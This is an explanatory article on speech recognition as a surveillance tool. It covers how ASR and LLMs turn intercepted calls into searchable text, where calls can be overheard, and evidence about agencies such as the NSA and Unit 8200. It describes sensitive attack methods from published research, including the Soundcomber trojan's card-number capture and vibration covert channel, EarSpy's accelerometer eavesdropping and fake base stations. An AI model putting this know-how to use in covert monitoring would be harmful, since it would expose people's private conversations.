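# Speech recognition as a surveillance tool: automatic monitoring of phone calls and voice messages

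## How phone speech becomes searchable text

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) software converts live or recorded speech into text. Dictation apps, video captions and voice assistants use it. Anyone with audio of other people's phone calls or voice messages (recorded clips sent through an app or left in a mailbox) can use it too. An intelligence agency, a prison, an employer or a thief can convert thousands of conversations into text, then search and sort them without listening to any. Someone who obtains the audio without the speakers' agreement is an eavesdropper. A particular ASR system is called a recogniser, and the text it produces is a transcript.

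Before such software existed, the time people had to listen limited how much could be monitored, since a person needs about an hour to hear an hour of talk. By 2004 the US National Security Agency (NSA) had a prototype that let analysts search voice recordings for keywords. *For Media Mining, the Future Is Now!* (2006), an article in the agency's internal newsletter, describes a programme meant to give analysts alerts in real time. Automatic transcripts have since become much better, and software can do far more with them.

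### From sound to words

A phone measures the varying voltage from its microphone at regular intervals, and each measurement is called a sample. Traditional telephone speech has 8,000 samples per second, compared with 16,000 in the audiobook recordings that researchers often use to test speech recognisers. A signal with 8,000 samples per second can carry only frequencies below 4,000 hertz, so a phone line loses much of the hiss that distinguishes an "s" from an "f".

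Suppose a caller takes two seconds to say "Meet me at the north gate at nine". That gives 16,000 samples. The software cuts them into about 200 overlapping slices, typically 25 milliseconds long with a new one starting every 10 milliseconds, and calculates how much energy each slice has at each frequency. Side by side, the slices form a spectrogram, a picture in which time runs across, frequency runs up, and brightness shows energy. A vowel appears as a stack of horizontal bands, and the "t" in "gate" appears as a gap followed by a thin vertical streak.

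A neural network, which is a very large mathematical function whose settings engineers fit to examples, then turns the spectrogram into text. The awkward part is alignment. There are 200 slices and 26 letters, and nobody has marked which slices belong to which letter. Tabrej, Deb and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era*, survey the main solutions. In connectionist temporal classification (CTC), the network gives every slice a probability for each letter and for an extra "blank" symbol. The software merges repeated letters and then deletes the blanks. With a hyphen for the blank, "CC-A-TT" and "-C-A-T-" both reduce to "CAT". The blank also makes double letters possible: "MEE-ET" reduces to "MEET", but "MEEEET" reduces to "MET". The probability of a whole sentence is the sum over every path π that reduces to it:

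$$P(\text{text} \mid \text{audio}) = \sum_{\pi \to \text{text}} \; \prod_{t} p(\pi_t \mid \text{audio})$$

The product in that formula treats each slice as independent of the others, given the audio. This makes CTC fast, because a computer can process all slices at once, but the network learns little about language. "North gait" sounds like "north gate", and the method does not favour the sensible spelling. Engineers therefore often add a separate language model, which scores how plausible a string of words is, and combine its score with CTC's using an adjustable weight.

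In an encoder-decoder network, the encoder condenses the audio and the decoder writes the text piece by piece. Each piece depends on the audio and on the text already written, so the network learns something about which words tend to follow others. OpenAI trained Whisper, the best-known example, on 680,000 hours of audio and transcripts from the internet. Transducers, a related design, can transcribe speech without waiting for later audio, so they suit live calls. These designs all replaced older systems in which engineers built an acoustic model, a pronunciation dictionary and a language model separately, and errors in one part carried over to the next.

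Many current recognisers use a large language model (LLM), the kind of network behind chatbots, as the decoder. *Distilling LLM Semantic Priors into Encoder-Only Multi-Talker ASR with Talker-Count Routing* (2026) describes the usual layout. A speech encoder turns the audio into a long series of lists of numbers. A projector shortens the series and converts it into the form in which the LLM normally receives words, and the LLM then writes the transcript. *Phonemes vs. Projectors* (2026) attributes the appeal of this design to the LLM's command of language and its world knowledge.

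Alibaba's recogniser, described in the *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026), illustrates what this adds. The projector outputs 12.5 number lists per second, so the caller's 200 slices become 25. The user can supply text along with the audio: earlier parts of the conversation, the expected language, or "hotwords", which are names and terms likely to come up. The model can use this context to choose between words that sound alike. An eavesdropper could use a watch list of names as hotwords, but the recogniser might then write a listed name where the speaker said something similar. Alibaba's team penalised such false insertions in training, along with invented passages.

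An optional setting removes fillers and repetitions from the transcript and, when speakers correct themselves, keeps only the corrected version. This is useful for dictation, but if the transcript is later used as evidence, it won't show where the speaker hesitated or changed their mind.

### Counting the errors

The standard measure of accuracy is the word error rate (WER). Someone writes down what the speaker really said, as a reference. Software then finds the smallest number of changes that turn the reference into the transcript, counting substituted words (S), deleted words (D) and inserted words (I), and divides by the number of words in the reference (N):

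$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Suppose a caller says "Meet me at the north gate at nine", which is eight words. If the transcript has "five" instead of "nine", it contains one substitution, so its word error rate (WER) is 1/8, or 12.5%, and the meeting time is wrong by four hours. A transcript that inserts "Don't" at the start also scores 12.5%, and so does one that only drops "the". Tabrej and colleagues call WER a blunt instrument because it gives "accept" for "except" the same weight as "to" for "two".

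Word error rate (WER) can exceed 100%, because a recogniser can insert any number of words. If the speaker says only "Yes" and the transcript reads "Yes it is", the WER is two inserted words divided by one spoken word, or 200%.

The character error rate (CER) is the same calculation on characters. Researchers prefer it for languages that do not put spaces between words. Changing "nine" to "five" alters two of the sentence's 26 letters, so the CER, not counting spaces, is 7.7%. This is lower than the word error rate, although the transcript still gets the appointment wrong.

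### One call through a monitoring system

How much an error matters depends on what happens to the transcript next. *Stop Bugging Me! Evading Modern-Day Wiretapping Using Adversarial Perturbations* (Mathov, Ben Senior and colleagues, 2020) describes each stage of a monitoring system in order to design a defence against it. The system is assumed, not based on inspection of a real one, but its outline fits the little that agencies and vendors have disclosed.

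The system first captures the call, either through malicious software on one speaker's device or by intercepting the audio in transit. Speech recognition software then transcribes it, and a topic detector assigns subjects to the transcript, each with a confidence score. For a call about meeting at the north gate, it might return "arranging a meeting, 0.91; travel, 0.40; weapons, 0.12". The operator chooses beforehand which topics to monitor and what score triggers an alert. If "arranging a meeting" is on the list and the threshold is 0.8, the system raises an alert and sends the call to a person for review. If only "weapons" is on the list, the score is too low to raise an alert.

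The system reports a possible match only above a set threshold, because reporting every weak match across a very large number of calls would produce so many false alarms that reviewers could not trust it. A higher threshold saves reviewers time but causes the system to miss more relevant calls. This step does not require the operator to delete calls that fall below the threshold.

The misheard "five" doesn't affect the topic detector, because the call is about a meeting either way, but it matters a great deal to a reviewer who reads the transcript without replaying the audio. Conversely, a transcript with too many errors to be worth reading may still be good enough for sorting calls by topic. Mathov and colleagues therefore object to CER as a measure of privacy, since a topic detector can identify the subject from a fraction of the conversation. They also point out that the speakers must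 hide the subject for the whole call, while an eavesdropper needs to catch it only once.

### What language models do with the transcripts

Searching calls with a list of topics finds only the topics someone thought to include. With an LLM, the operator can ask in ordinary language for something new each time, such as a summary of a week of calls, a translation, or every conversation in which a person seems to be short of money. To answer a question about a large archive, the system typically retrieves passages that look relevant, and the LLM writes an answer from them.

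Ordinary businesses already use the method. Co-op Legal Services, a British firm, uses software running on OpenAI's technology to analyse customer calls and grade staff against more than 50 criteria, according to Tech Times UK's *'You Are Being Watched'* (2026). A supervisor would need longer than the call itself to check that many points by hand.

+972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, cites sources who described smaller language models that the Israeli army used to classify intercepted conversations, transcribe them, translate them from spoken Arabic into Hebrew and search them for keywords. Commanders who knew no Arabic could read the results without going through the army's language centres. A larger model, still in training in the second half of 2024, was meant to answer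 questions about named individuals. Ori Goshen, co-founder of the Israeli company AI21 Labs, gave the example of asking whether two people had ever met, and warned that such models often produce nonsensical answers, known as hallucinations.

Each added stage can introduce new errors. A Hebrew summary of an Arabic transcript can contain a recognition error, a translation error and a detail invented by the summariser, and a commander who reads only Hebrew cannot tell which of these it contains, if any. LLM-based recognisers may also remove some of these stages. One version of Alibaba's model answers questions directly from the audio, so an operator could query a call without first transcribing it.

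### Recording, metadata, keywords and voices

People often run ASR together with several other techniques that an eavesdropper can use with it or instead of it. Applied to the call about the north gate, they give quite different results:

| Technique | What the eavesdropper gets |
| --- | --- |
| Recording | Two seconds of sound, which someone still has to hear or process |
| Metadata analysis | This number called that number at 18:02, for 41 seconds |
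| Keyword spotting | "Gate" occurs 1.2 seconds into the sentence |
| ASR | "Meet me at the north gate at five" |
| Speaker identification | The voice matches a stored profile |

Metadata is data about a call, such as the numbers, the time and the duration. It reveals a great deal about who knows whom, and because it needs no audio, preventing transcription does not protect against its use. Cox (2026) reported in *ICE Is Paying AT&T to Dig Through a Mountain of Call Records*, citing an internal document from US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), that the agency pays the telephone company AT&T to have the company's analysts search its raw call data. Civil liberties experts told Cox that the data can include trillions of phone records and location data.

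Keyword spotting searches audio for chosen words without transcribing everything. Older systems could find only the words they were trained on. *Massive Open-Vocabulary Keyword Spotting* (2026) defines open-vocabulary keyword spotting as a search in which the user can look for any word. *Keyword Spotting with Hyper-Matched Filters for Small Footprint Devices* (Segal-Feldman, Bradlow and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-vocabulary system for small devices. One network converts the typed keyword into a filter for that word, and a second network uses the filter to decide whether the word occurs in the recording.

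An eavesdropper can also search finished transcripts for words. The Hill's *Docs reveal how NSA turns phone calls into searchable text* mentions "detonator" and "hydrogen peroxide" as the kind of term an NSA analyst might use. A text search misses words the recogniser got wrong, but keyword spotting can still find them by searching the network's probabilities. When a caller says "nine", the network may give "five" a probability of 0.48 and "nine" 0.45. The transcript keeps only "five", but a search through the probabilities still finds "nine", so transcription errors protect callers less than they seem to. *Typhoon ASR Edge* (2026) describes a small Thai recogniser that works this way, and shows it recovering a name that the transcript had turned into a different one.

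Speaker identification determines who is speaking, not what they say. The software reduces a voice sample to a set of numbers, called a voice profile or voiceprint, and compares it with others. LEO Technologies, a Texas company, sells prisons a system that does this to catch inmates who call on someone else's PIN. *New AI listens to every prison call to identify speakers* (Stan, 2026) notes that the press release stresses human review of every finding, while the product page invites agencies to upload any voice sample and search all conversations for it. Speaker identification differs from diarization, in which a recogniser divides a transcript into "speaker 0" and "speaker 1". Those labels apply only within one recording, but the speakers' names can come from a voice profile or the metadata.

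### Why an old recording can become readable

Recorded calls can be searched later with better software. The NSA's early keyword system could search incoming calls in real time, and analysts could also use it to search repeatedly through months of past traffic, according to an agency memo quoted in Security Affairs' *RHINEHART, VoiceRT, how NSA converted spoken words into text*. Jennifer Granick, then civil liberties director at the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, asked in Stanford CIS's *How the NSA Converts Spoken Words Into Searchable Text* whether an agency could store all American phone calls for a time, transcribe them and search the text.

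Languages show the effect most clearly. For a long time a call in a language with few speakers, or in a strong dialect, was safe from machines because no recogniser existed for it. Meta's *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) covers more than 1,600 languages, and it works as well on a file from 2015 as on one from this morning, if the sound quality is the same. Developers also need far less transcribed speech than they once did. In 2020, wav2vec 2.0, a network that had first learned from 53,000 hours of untranscribed audio, reached state-of-the-art results on English audiobooks after training on as little as ten minutes of transcribed speech. (Spontaneous speech on a bad line is harder.)

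Recorded calls and messages can also be used to train AI models. An Israeli intelligence officer told a conference that existing language models could handle only standard Arabic, not the spoken dialects, so the army trained its own on 100 billion words of Arabic, obtained partly by surveillance. A security source told +972 Magazine that even a call telling someone to come outside was "gold" for training. Scripps News reported that Securus, a prison telephone company in the United States, has built a model from years of inmates' calls and messages. The inmates knew they were being recorded, but according to Prison Phone Justice's *An AI model from Securus aims to expand phone call monitoring*, they probably did not know that their calls could train an AI model.

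Software cannot recover sound that the phone line or compression removed, although a better recogniser can transcribe what remains more accurately. An intercepted call that is still encrypted cannot be transcribed until someone obtains the key, and audio that the holder has deleted cannot be transcribed at all. The retention period therefore matters as much as the quality of today's software, but new uses of old calls may not have one. Manríquez (2026) reported in *ICE Plans AI Spy Tools Targeting Detainees* that ICE wants to build voice profiles from millions of calls already in its archives. When a would-be contractor asked how long the agency would keep the profiles, ICE replied that it had not specified a period.

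## Finding the points where calls and voice messages can be overheard

Since a recogniser can't transcribe encrypted audio, anyone who wants to protect a conversation has to know where the speech exists in the clear and who can get at it there. Suppose the caller from the earlier example says "Meet me at the north gate at nine" in three ways: in an ordinary phone call, in a call through an end-to-end encrypted app, and in a voice message. (With end-to-end encryption, only the communicating devices can undo the encryption, so the companies in between cannot read the content.)

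### An ordinary carrier call

Anyone within earshot can hear the caller speak. The phone's microphone picks up the voice, and the phone converts it to samples, compresses them for transmission with a codec, and encrypts the result for the radio link to the nearest mast. The encryption protects only that link, so the carrier can decode the speech inside its own network. If the other person uses a different carrier, the first carrier passes the call to the second, which encrypts it again for the last radio link. The other phone then plays the speech to the listener.

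To intercept a call's radio signal, an eavesdropper has to be near one of the phones and defeat the encryption, for instance with a fake base station that makes the phone fall back to an older, weaker standard. Someone with access to either carrier's network doesn't have to do either and can be on another continent. The other party may also be recording the call, as businesses and prisons routinely do.

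Carriers also own equipment built to copy calls. In the United States, a 1994 law, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, requires carriers and equipment makers to build in the ability to carry out lawful surveillance requests. In 2005 the telecoms regulator, the FCC, extended it to broadband providers and to internet call services that connect with the ordinary phone network. When an agency presents a valid order, the carrier enters the target's number. The network then sends the agency a copy of each call, and the people talking hear nothing unusual.

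This is targeted interception, because someone has to name the line. But the equipment will copy whichever line its operator enters, and the operator may be an intruder. In 2004 and 2005 unknown attackers ran hidden software in the exchanges of Vodafone Greece, and investigators eventually found it in four of them. *The Athens Affair* (IEEE Spectrum, 2007) reports that the tapped phones included those of the prime minister, the defence and foreign ministers, activists and journalists. Diomidis Spinellis, who co-wrote that article, explained in *A Phone Exchange Rootkit* that the software used the exchange's own lawful-interception capability. The security researcher Matt Blaze took the case as evidence that such interfaces become inviting targets. Steven Bellovin agreed, and added that logging and procedure, both of which Spinellis had found severely lacking, matter as much.

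Copies that reach the agency are vulnerable there too. In February 2026 the FBI opened an inquiry into abnormal activity on a network it uses to manage wiretaps. Bloomberg Law's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026) reports that the network holds data from electronic surveillance and personal details of people under investigation. TechRepublic's *FBI Declares Surveillance System Breach a ‘Major Incident’* (2026) attributed the intrusion to hackers linked to China.

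### Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that US officials tie to the Chinese state, carried out the largest known intrusion into phone networks. The group's activity began in 2019 and stayed hidden until 2024. In December 2024 a White House official confirmed a ninth American telecoms victim, and an Associated Press story in Fortune (2024) said the campaign gave Beijing access to the private texts and phone conversations of an unknown number of Americans. According to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025), the intruders also breached several carriers' lawful-interception systems, which store wiretap requests. Even without any audio, a foreign intelligence service can learn from those requests which of its agents the Americans are watching.

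The most careful official statement on how much speech the Salt Typhoon intruders obtained is an FBI (2025) appeal for information, which lists call logs, "a limited number of private communications involving identified victims", and some information covered by court-ordered requests. The metadata theft was therefore very large, but the known theft of content was narrow and aimed at chosen people. Digital Watch's *FBI says China’s Salt Typhoon breached millions of Americans’ data* reports that the targets included more than 100 current and former administration officials. The limited theft of content may reflect what the intruders wanted more than what they were able to take, since access to a carrier's network is a reasonable starting point for bulk interception.

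Estimates of Salt Typhoon's spread have grown, partly because they count different things. In November 2026 Bloomberg was still writing that "at least nine" American telecoms companies had been compromised. The FBI's figure of about 200 American organisations includes other kinds of organisation as well. Michael Machtinger, a senior FBI cyber official, said in February 2026 that the group had also compromised targets in more than 80 other countries and that the threat was "still very, very much ongoing", according to CyberScoop's *FBI: Threats from Salt Typhoon are ‘still very much ongoing’* (2026). He also noted that the group had relied on basic weaknesses and had not needed exotic tools.

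Some of those weaknesses were known. A June 2022 report for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned that outsiders could easily compromise American phone networks from anywhere in the world. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reported that CISA withheld it for four years. One vulnerability the report described was SS7, the decades-old protocol that carriers use to route calls to each other. Former officials told Gallagher that Salt Typhoon used SS7 for some early reconnaissance but got into the networks by other means. Senator Ron Wyden argues that publishing the report in 2022 would have given Congress time to impose security standards and prevent the hacks. That is hard to judge, since fixing SS7 alone would not have kept the group out.

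T-Mobile says the attackers came in through another provider's connection, impersonating a trusted router at the edge of its network, and that its defences stopped them before they reached customers' calls, voice messages or texts. TeleSemana's *T-Mobile revela cómo contuvo a Salt Typhoon* (2026) points out that the company published too little technical detail for outsiders to verify this. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds*, reported on a House investigation into three Chinese state-owned carriers that had kept equipment and network connections in the United States. One of their networks appeared on routes to Salt Typhoon's servers.

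A customer can't tell from the handset whether their carrier's network has been compromised. For an ordinary call, it is prudent to assume that both carriers, any agency with a legal order and anyone who has broken into either network can obtain the audio.

### An encrypted app call

If the caller uses an app with end-to-end encryption, the microphone and codec work as they do in an ordinary call, but the app encrypts the speech before it leaves the phone, and only the other person's app can decrypt it. The mobile carrier, the internet provider and the app company's servers all carry the call but cannot decrypt it. A wiretap on the line captures scrambled data, plus metadata about who was connected and when.

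The remaining places where a conversation can be overheard are the two phones and the rooms they are in. Both phones matter equally, because a conversation can be overheard through the friend's phone even if the caller's is secure.

An ordinary app with microphone permission has difficulty recording calls. Since Android 10, released in 2019, an app that tries to record during another app's call normally gets silence, unless the user has given it special accessibility access. Apple's system is at least as strict. Such an app can more easily pick up conversation in the room when the app is open and no call is in progress.

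Commercial spyware, which private companies sell to governments, gets around such rules by breaking the phone's security and taking control of the operating system. In November 2025 Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a previously unknown example that it named LANDFALL. The spyware attacked Samsung Galaxy phones through a malformed image file, apparently sent over WhatsApp, that exploited a flaw in Samsung's image-processing software. The earliest samples dated from July 2024, and Samsung fixed the flaw in April 2025, so attackers could use it for months before the fix. According to Unit 42, LANDFALL could record calls and microphone audio and collect photos, contacts and location data. Likely targets were in Iraq, Iran, Turkey and Morocco. Unit 42 did not establish which company made it.

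Someone with spyware on a phone can hear outgoing speech before the app encrypts it and incoming speech after the app decrypts it, and can switch on the microphone between calls. Such tools are expensive, and their operators use them on selected people rather than collecting everyone's calls, as an operator inside a carrier might.

### Soundcomber, a trojan that listened for card numbers

Researchers have also studied how much speech a malicious app could extract without breaking the phone's security. *Soundcomber* (Schlegel, Zhang and colleagues, 2011) presented a trojan (a harmful program disguised as a useful one) for Android phones. It posed as something like a voice memo app, had no internet access, and needed permission only to use the microphone and to see whether a call was in progress.

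Soundcomber started recording whenever the user placed a call. Afterwards it ran speech recognition on the opening seconds and compared the words with a list of bank hotlines. The recogniser consistently transcribed the word "bank" in HSBC's greeting as "banking", so the researchers added "banking" to HSBC's keywords, which let the greeting be matched despite the error.

Once Soundcomber had identified the bank, it followed a stored map of the phone menu. Chase customers pressed 2, 2 and 1 before entering a card number, so it looked for those key presses and took the 16 digits that followed. When a user types a digit, the phone plays two tones at once (770 and 1,209 hertz for a "4"), and the microphone picks them up faintly through the phone's body. Soundcomber measured the energy at each possible frequency and counted a tone as present if its energy was at least twice the average for that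 frequency over the recording. For spoken digits, it ran a small recogniser on the phone.

Processing the audio on the phone left much less data to send. A minute of recorded audio took up about 94 kilobytes, while a card number took up at most 16 bytes. Soundcomber had no internet access, so it passed the number to a second malicious app that did, by changing the phone's vibration settings in a coded sequence that the other app could read. That channel carried 87 bits per second, enough to pass on a card number in under a second. Two antivirus apps detected nothing.

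In small, scripted tests, three participants made simulated calls with computer-generated card numbers. The software recovered 55% of spoken numbers without error and another 20% with one digit wrong or missing. It got 85% of typed numbers exactly right and the remaining 15% with one error. A single error gives little protection because the last digit of a card number is a checksum. For each of the 16 positions, only one replacement digit makes the sum come out right, so a thief who knows that one digit is wrong has 16 candidates to try.

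The weakest step was recognising the bank. Of 20 recordings of real hotlines, Soundcomber identified 11, mistook one for another bank and missed eight. If the errors at the two stages are independent, the complete attack would have captured about 30% of spoken numbers (0.55 × 0.55) and 47% of typed ones without error. Soundcomber raised no false alarms on 20 simulated ordinary conversations, but it also extracted nothing from them. It could find a number in a predictable menu but could not follow two people talking freely.

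Android has since restricted recording in the background and during calls, which blocks the route that Soundcomber took. But Soundcomber was limited to digits partly because phones were slow at the time. In tests, identifying a hotline from a six-second greeting took about 35 seconds of processing. Phones can now transcribe whole conversations as people speak, so a malicious app that did get the audio would no longer need to know the hotline's menu in advance.

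### EarSpy and the motion sensor

An app that cannot use the microphone may still get information about speech from the phone's accelerometer, the sensor that detects movement. The accelerometer responds slightly to vibrations from the phone's own speaker, and apps can read it without asking the user. Earlier work, including an attack called Spearphone, had recovered speech information this way from the loudspeaker. In *EarSpy*, Mahdad, Zhao and colleagues (2022) tried it with the earpiece, which people expect to be private. They reasoned that the stronger top speaker in recent stereo phones might shake the phone enough for the accelerometer to detect.

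Accelerometers take far fewer samples per second than microphones, 420 on one of the phones they used. That should limit the sensor to frequencies below 210 hertz, which excludes most of speech. But higher frequencies do not simply vanish. They reappear as false low ones, an effect called aliasing:

$$f_a = |f - N f_s|$$

Here *f* is the true frequency, *f*ₛ the sampling rate and *N* the whole number that brings the result closest to zero. A component of the voice at 1,030 hertz, sampled 420 times a second, appears at |1,030 − 2 × 420| = 190 hertz. The sensor data therefore contains a distorted trace of the speech, and a classifier can learn its patterns.

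The team played public speech recordings through the earpieces of two OnePlus phones while someone sat holding the phone as if on a call. The tests used no live calls. Software picked out the stretches of data that seemed to contain words and calculated features for each. Classifiers trained on part of this data then predicted the speaker's sex or identity, or the digit spoken.

| Task | Best result | Pure chance |
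| --- | --- | --- |
| Male or female, ten actors speaking German | 98.66% | 50% |
| Male or female, four actors speaking English | 79.37% | 50% |
| Which of three speakers | 91.24% (the abstract gives 92.6%) | 33% |
| Which of four speakers | 64.60% | 25% |
| Which digit, zero to nine | 56.42% | 10% |

The 56% accuracy applies only to the 788 of 1,500 spoken digits that the software found. The attack therefore got about 30% of all the digits right, which is the figure to compare with a transcript. At that rate, it would recover a whole six-digit passcode about once in 1,500 attempts, again assuming independent errors. Accuracy on the second phone was lower, at 41.59% of the digits found. The classifier had to choose among only ten known words, so it was far from able to transcribe a sentence such as "Meet me at the north gate at nine."

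The set-up also has a flaw that may have inflated the results. The team played the recordings one category at a time in a single session, so if the sensor's readings drifted slowly, the classifier could partly learn the drift. Removing everything below 1 hertz destroyed much of the useful information, which suggests drift because speech should contribute little at those frequencies. Mahdad and colleagues repeated the sex-recognition test with the phone in a clamp and still got 97.3%, which rules out hand movement but not drift in the sensor itself. The vibration is certainly real, since some individual words remained visible even with everything below 8 hertz removed, but how much speech it carries is less clear than the percentages suggest.

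Google had already restricted the sensors by then. Apps built for Android 12 (2021) or later get at most 200 accelerometer readings per second unless they declare an extra permission. At that rate the 1,030-hertz component appears at 30 hertz, so the limit scrambles the speech further without removing it. Recognition of the speaker's sex fell from 98.6% to 90.97%. The team did not report digit recognition at 200 readings per second, which would have been more useful. For most people this attack is a much smaller concern than the carrier or an unpatched phone.

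### Do phones listen in order to target adverts?

Researchers who looked for secret recording have not found it, although many people have talked about a product and then seen an advert for it. Pan, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Panoptispy*, ran 17,260 Android apps with automated software that tapped through their screens, and examined the data they sent. No app sent out microphone recordings without cause, but some sent screenshots or videos of the user's screen to other companies. In 2019 the security company Wandera played pet-food adverts to an iPhone and a Samsung phone for half an hour a day, and kept identical phones in a silent room. After three days it saw no matching adverts and no notable difference in data use between the two pairs.

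Constant recording also looks unlikely because of the amount of data it would send. At Soundcomber's 94 kilobytes per minute, 16 waking hours come to about 90 megabytes a day, which would show up in traffic measurements. An app that transcribed speech on the phone could easily hide its traffic, since an hour of continuous talk is about 9,000 words, or some 50 kilobytes of text. Neither test would reliably have caught such an app, and both predate phones that transcribe well. But the app would still need the microphone for hours, and iPhones since 2020 and Android phones since 2021 have shown an on-screen indicator whenever an app uses the microphone.

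Marketing firms have themselves fed the suspicion that devices listen to conversations to target adverts. In 2023 and 2024 the news site 404 Media reported that Cox Media Group, an American media company, was pitching a service called "Active Listening", which supposedly used conversations picked up by smart devices to find likely customers. Its sales slides named Google, Amazon and Facebook as partners. Google removed the company from its partner programme after the reports, and Amazon denied ever working with it on the service. Cox Media Group responded that it did not listen to conversations and had bought data from other firms. Nobody has produced evidence that the service worked as described, and a sales pitch is weak evidence that it did. Advertisers can usually explain a well-timed advert by searches, purchases, location and friends' browsing, and people forget the thousands of adverts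 that matched nothing they had said.

Voice assistants listen constantly, but in a limited way. A small program on the device checks incoming sound for a wake word such as "Hey Siri", which is keyword spotting with a single target. The assistant waits for a match before processing the speech that follows, often on the company's servers. When the program mistakes another sound for the wake word, the device records people who never addressed it. Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020), in *When Speakers Are All Ears*, played 134 hours of television to smart speakers twice and observed cases of 0.95 false activations per hour. On some devices, a tenth of these lasted ten seconds or more, long enough to catch several sentences.

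In 2019 the Guardian reported that contractors checking Siri's accuracy regularly heard confidential conversations recorded after accidental activations. Apple agreed to pay $95 million to settle a lawsuit over such recordings, in a deal made public in January 2025. Two plaintiffs said they had seen adverts for Air Jordan shoes and Olive Garden restaurants after mentioning them. Google agreed in January 2026 to pay $68 million to settle similar claims about its Assistant. Both companies denied wrongdoing. Although accidental recording is well documented, there is no comparable evidence that the recordings influenced adverts, and because the cases settled, no court decided whether they had.

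### A voice message

When the caller records "Meet me at the north gate at nine" as a voice message in an encrypted app, the message is as safe crossing the network as an encrypted call. But unlike most calls, it is stored afterwards, on both her phone and her friend's. If either of them backs up the app to an online account, there is a third copy, and if both do, a fourth. WhatsApp has offered end-to-end encryption for backups since 2021, but users have to switch it on. Without it, the storage company can read the backup, and so can anyone with a court order or the account password.

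An eavesdropper can get a voice message months after it was recorded. Anyone who unlocks either phone can play it, whether a police officer with extraction equipment or a jealous partner. Spyware installed in June can collect messages from January. The recipient can also forward the message to people the sender has never met, or play it over the loudspeaker on a train. The loudspeaker shakes the phone harder than the earpiece does. According to Mahdad and colleagues, Spearphone recognised 80% of digits from the loudspeaker's vibrations.

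A message left in a carrier's voicemail is less protected, because the carrier stores it in a form it can play back. In the 2000s, journalists at British tabloids listened to the voicemail of politicians, celebrities and crime victims, often by dialling in and entering a default PIN, which took no technical skill.

The table below applies the three cases to each point of exposure. The third case is a message sent through an encrypted app.

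| Exposure point | Who can listen, and what they need | Carrier call | Encrypted app call | Voice message |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Room at either end | Bystanders; a voice assistant that activates by mistake | Yes | Yes | Yes, and again at each replay aloud |
| Either phone, spyware | An operator who has broken the phone's security | Yes | Yes | Yes, including old messages |
| Either phone, ordinary app | An app maker with microphone permission | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |
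| Either phone, motion sensor | Any installed app | Fragments, in laboratory tests | Fragments, in laboratory tests | More if replayed on the loudspeaker |
| Radio link | Someone nearby who defeats the carrier's encryption | Yes | No | No |
| Carrier's network | Staff, agencies with an order, intruders | Yes | No, metadata only | No, metadata only |
| App company's servers | Staff, agencies with an order, intruders | Not involved | No, metadata only | No, metadata only |
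| Copies on the phones | Anyone who can unlock one | Only if someone recorded it | Only if someone recorded it | Yes |
| Online backups | Storage company, agencies with an order, anyone with the password | Only if someone recorded it | Only if someone recorded it | Yes, unless the backup is end-to-end encrypted |

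## Establishing who monitors calls automatically

Carriers, intelligence agencies, prisons, employers and thieves can all obtain other people's calls. It is harder to establish whether any of them runs speech recognition on the audio, because transcription happens on their own computers and leaves no trace on the phone. The public evidence ranges from signed contracts to newspaper speculation and supports some well-known claims much better than others.

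### Grading the evidence

The best evidence that an organisation monitors calls automatically is an official document, such as a law, a contract, a court filing or a company's admission about its own conduct. Leaked documents are nearly as good, since their writers were not addressing the public, but they cover only the time before the leak and may contain boasting meant for colleagues. Accounts from several people who worked on a system are weaker, especially if the people are anonymous and readers have to trust the journalist's checks. A vendor's claim shows that a product is on sale, but not that it works or who has bought it. The weakest evidence is inference, where observers conclude that an organisation transcribes calls because it has the audio, the software and a motive.

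Storage and transcription also need separate proof. Suppose an agency has recorded a caller saying "Meet me at the north gate at nine". An officer who already suspects her can look up her number and play the call. If the agency has also transcribed its recordings, an officer who has never heard of her can search for "north gate" and find her. Storage bills, retention laws and recordings played in court prove only that someone kept the audio. Proof of transcription could be a contract for speech-to-text software, a machine transcript in a case file, or testimony from staff who read the transcripts.

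### The NSA

Among intelligence agencies, the NSA has the best-documented record of automatic transcription, but the documents are old. Dan Froomkin's *The Computers Are Listening* (The Intercept, 2015) draws on files that the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden took in 2013. The agency was producing rough transcripts of calls, along with phonetic versions, which record the sounds of a conversation so that analysts can search for names that are in no dictionary. Analysts called this "Google for Voice". Froomkin found examples from Iraq, Afghanistan and Latin America, but could not tell from the files how widely the agency used the tools or how often it used them on calls involving Americans.

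In 2014 Barton Gellman and Ashkan Soltani, drawing on the same leak, reported in the Washington Post that an NSA programme called MYSTIC could record every phone call in one foreign country and keep the recordings for 30 days. Analysts listened to well under one per cent of the calls, but they sent millions of clips a month for processing and longer storage. Neither article established that the agency ran speech recognition on a whole country's calls.

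There is official evidence that American agencies wanted this capability in many languages. From 2012 to 2016, IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, openly paid for a programme called Babel. Its teams had to build keyword search for unfamiliar languages quickly, in as little as a week by the end, working largely with recorded telephone conversations. The NSA probably still transcribes calls, since the software has become far better. But outsiders have had no comparable view of its voice tools since 2013, so any statement about its present practice is an inference.

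### Unit 8200 and Microsoft's cloud

Unit 8200 is the Israeli army's counterpart to the NSA. In August 2025 The Guardian's *‘A million calls an hour’*, a joint investigation with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, revealed that the unit had been storing recordings of Palestinians' mobile calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud service since 2022. The reporters drew on leaked Microsoft files and 11 sources from the company and Israeli military intelligence.

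According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, the unit's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of people it classed as suspects, while Azure let it hold the calls of millions. It typically kept them for about a month, or longer when needed. An officer could therefore play back the past calls of someone who had only just come to the unit's attention, which is the main practical difference between bulk and targeted interception.

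"A million calls an hour" was a slogan inside the unit, and +972 Magazine describes it as the project's goal. About five million Palestinians live in Gaza and the West Bank. An average of a million calls an hour would mean nearly five calls a day from each of them, including infants, so the figure makes more sense as a peak or an ambition.

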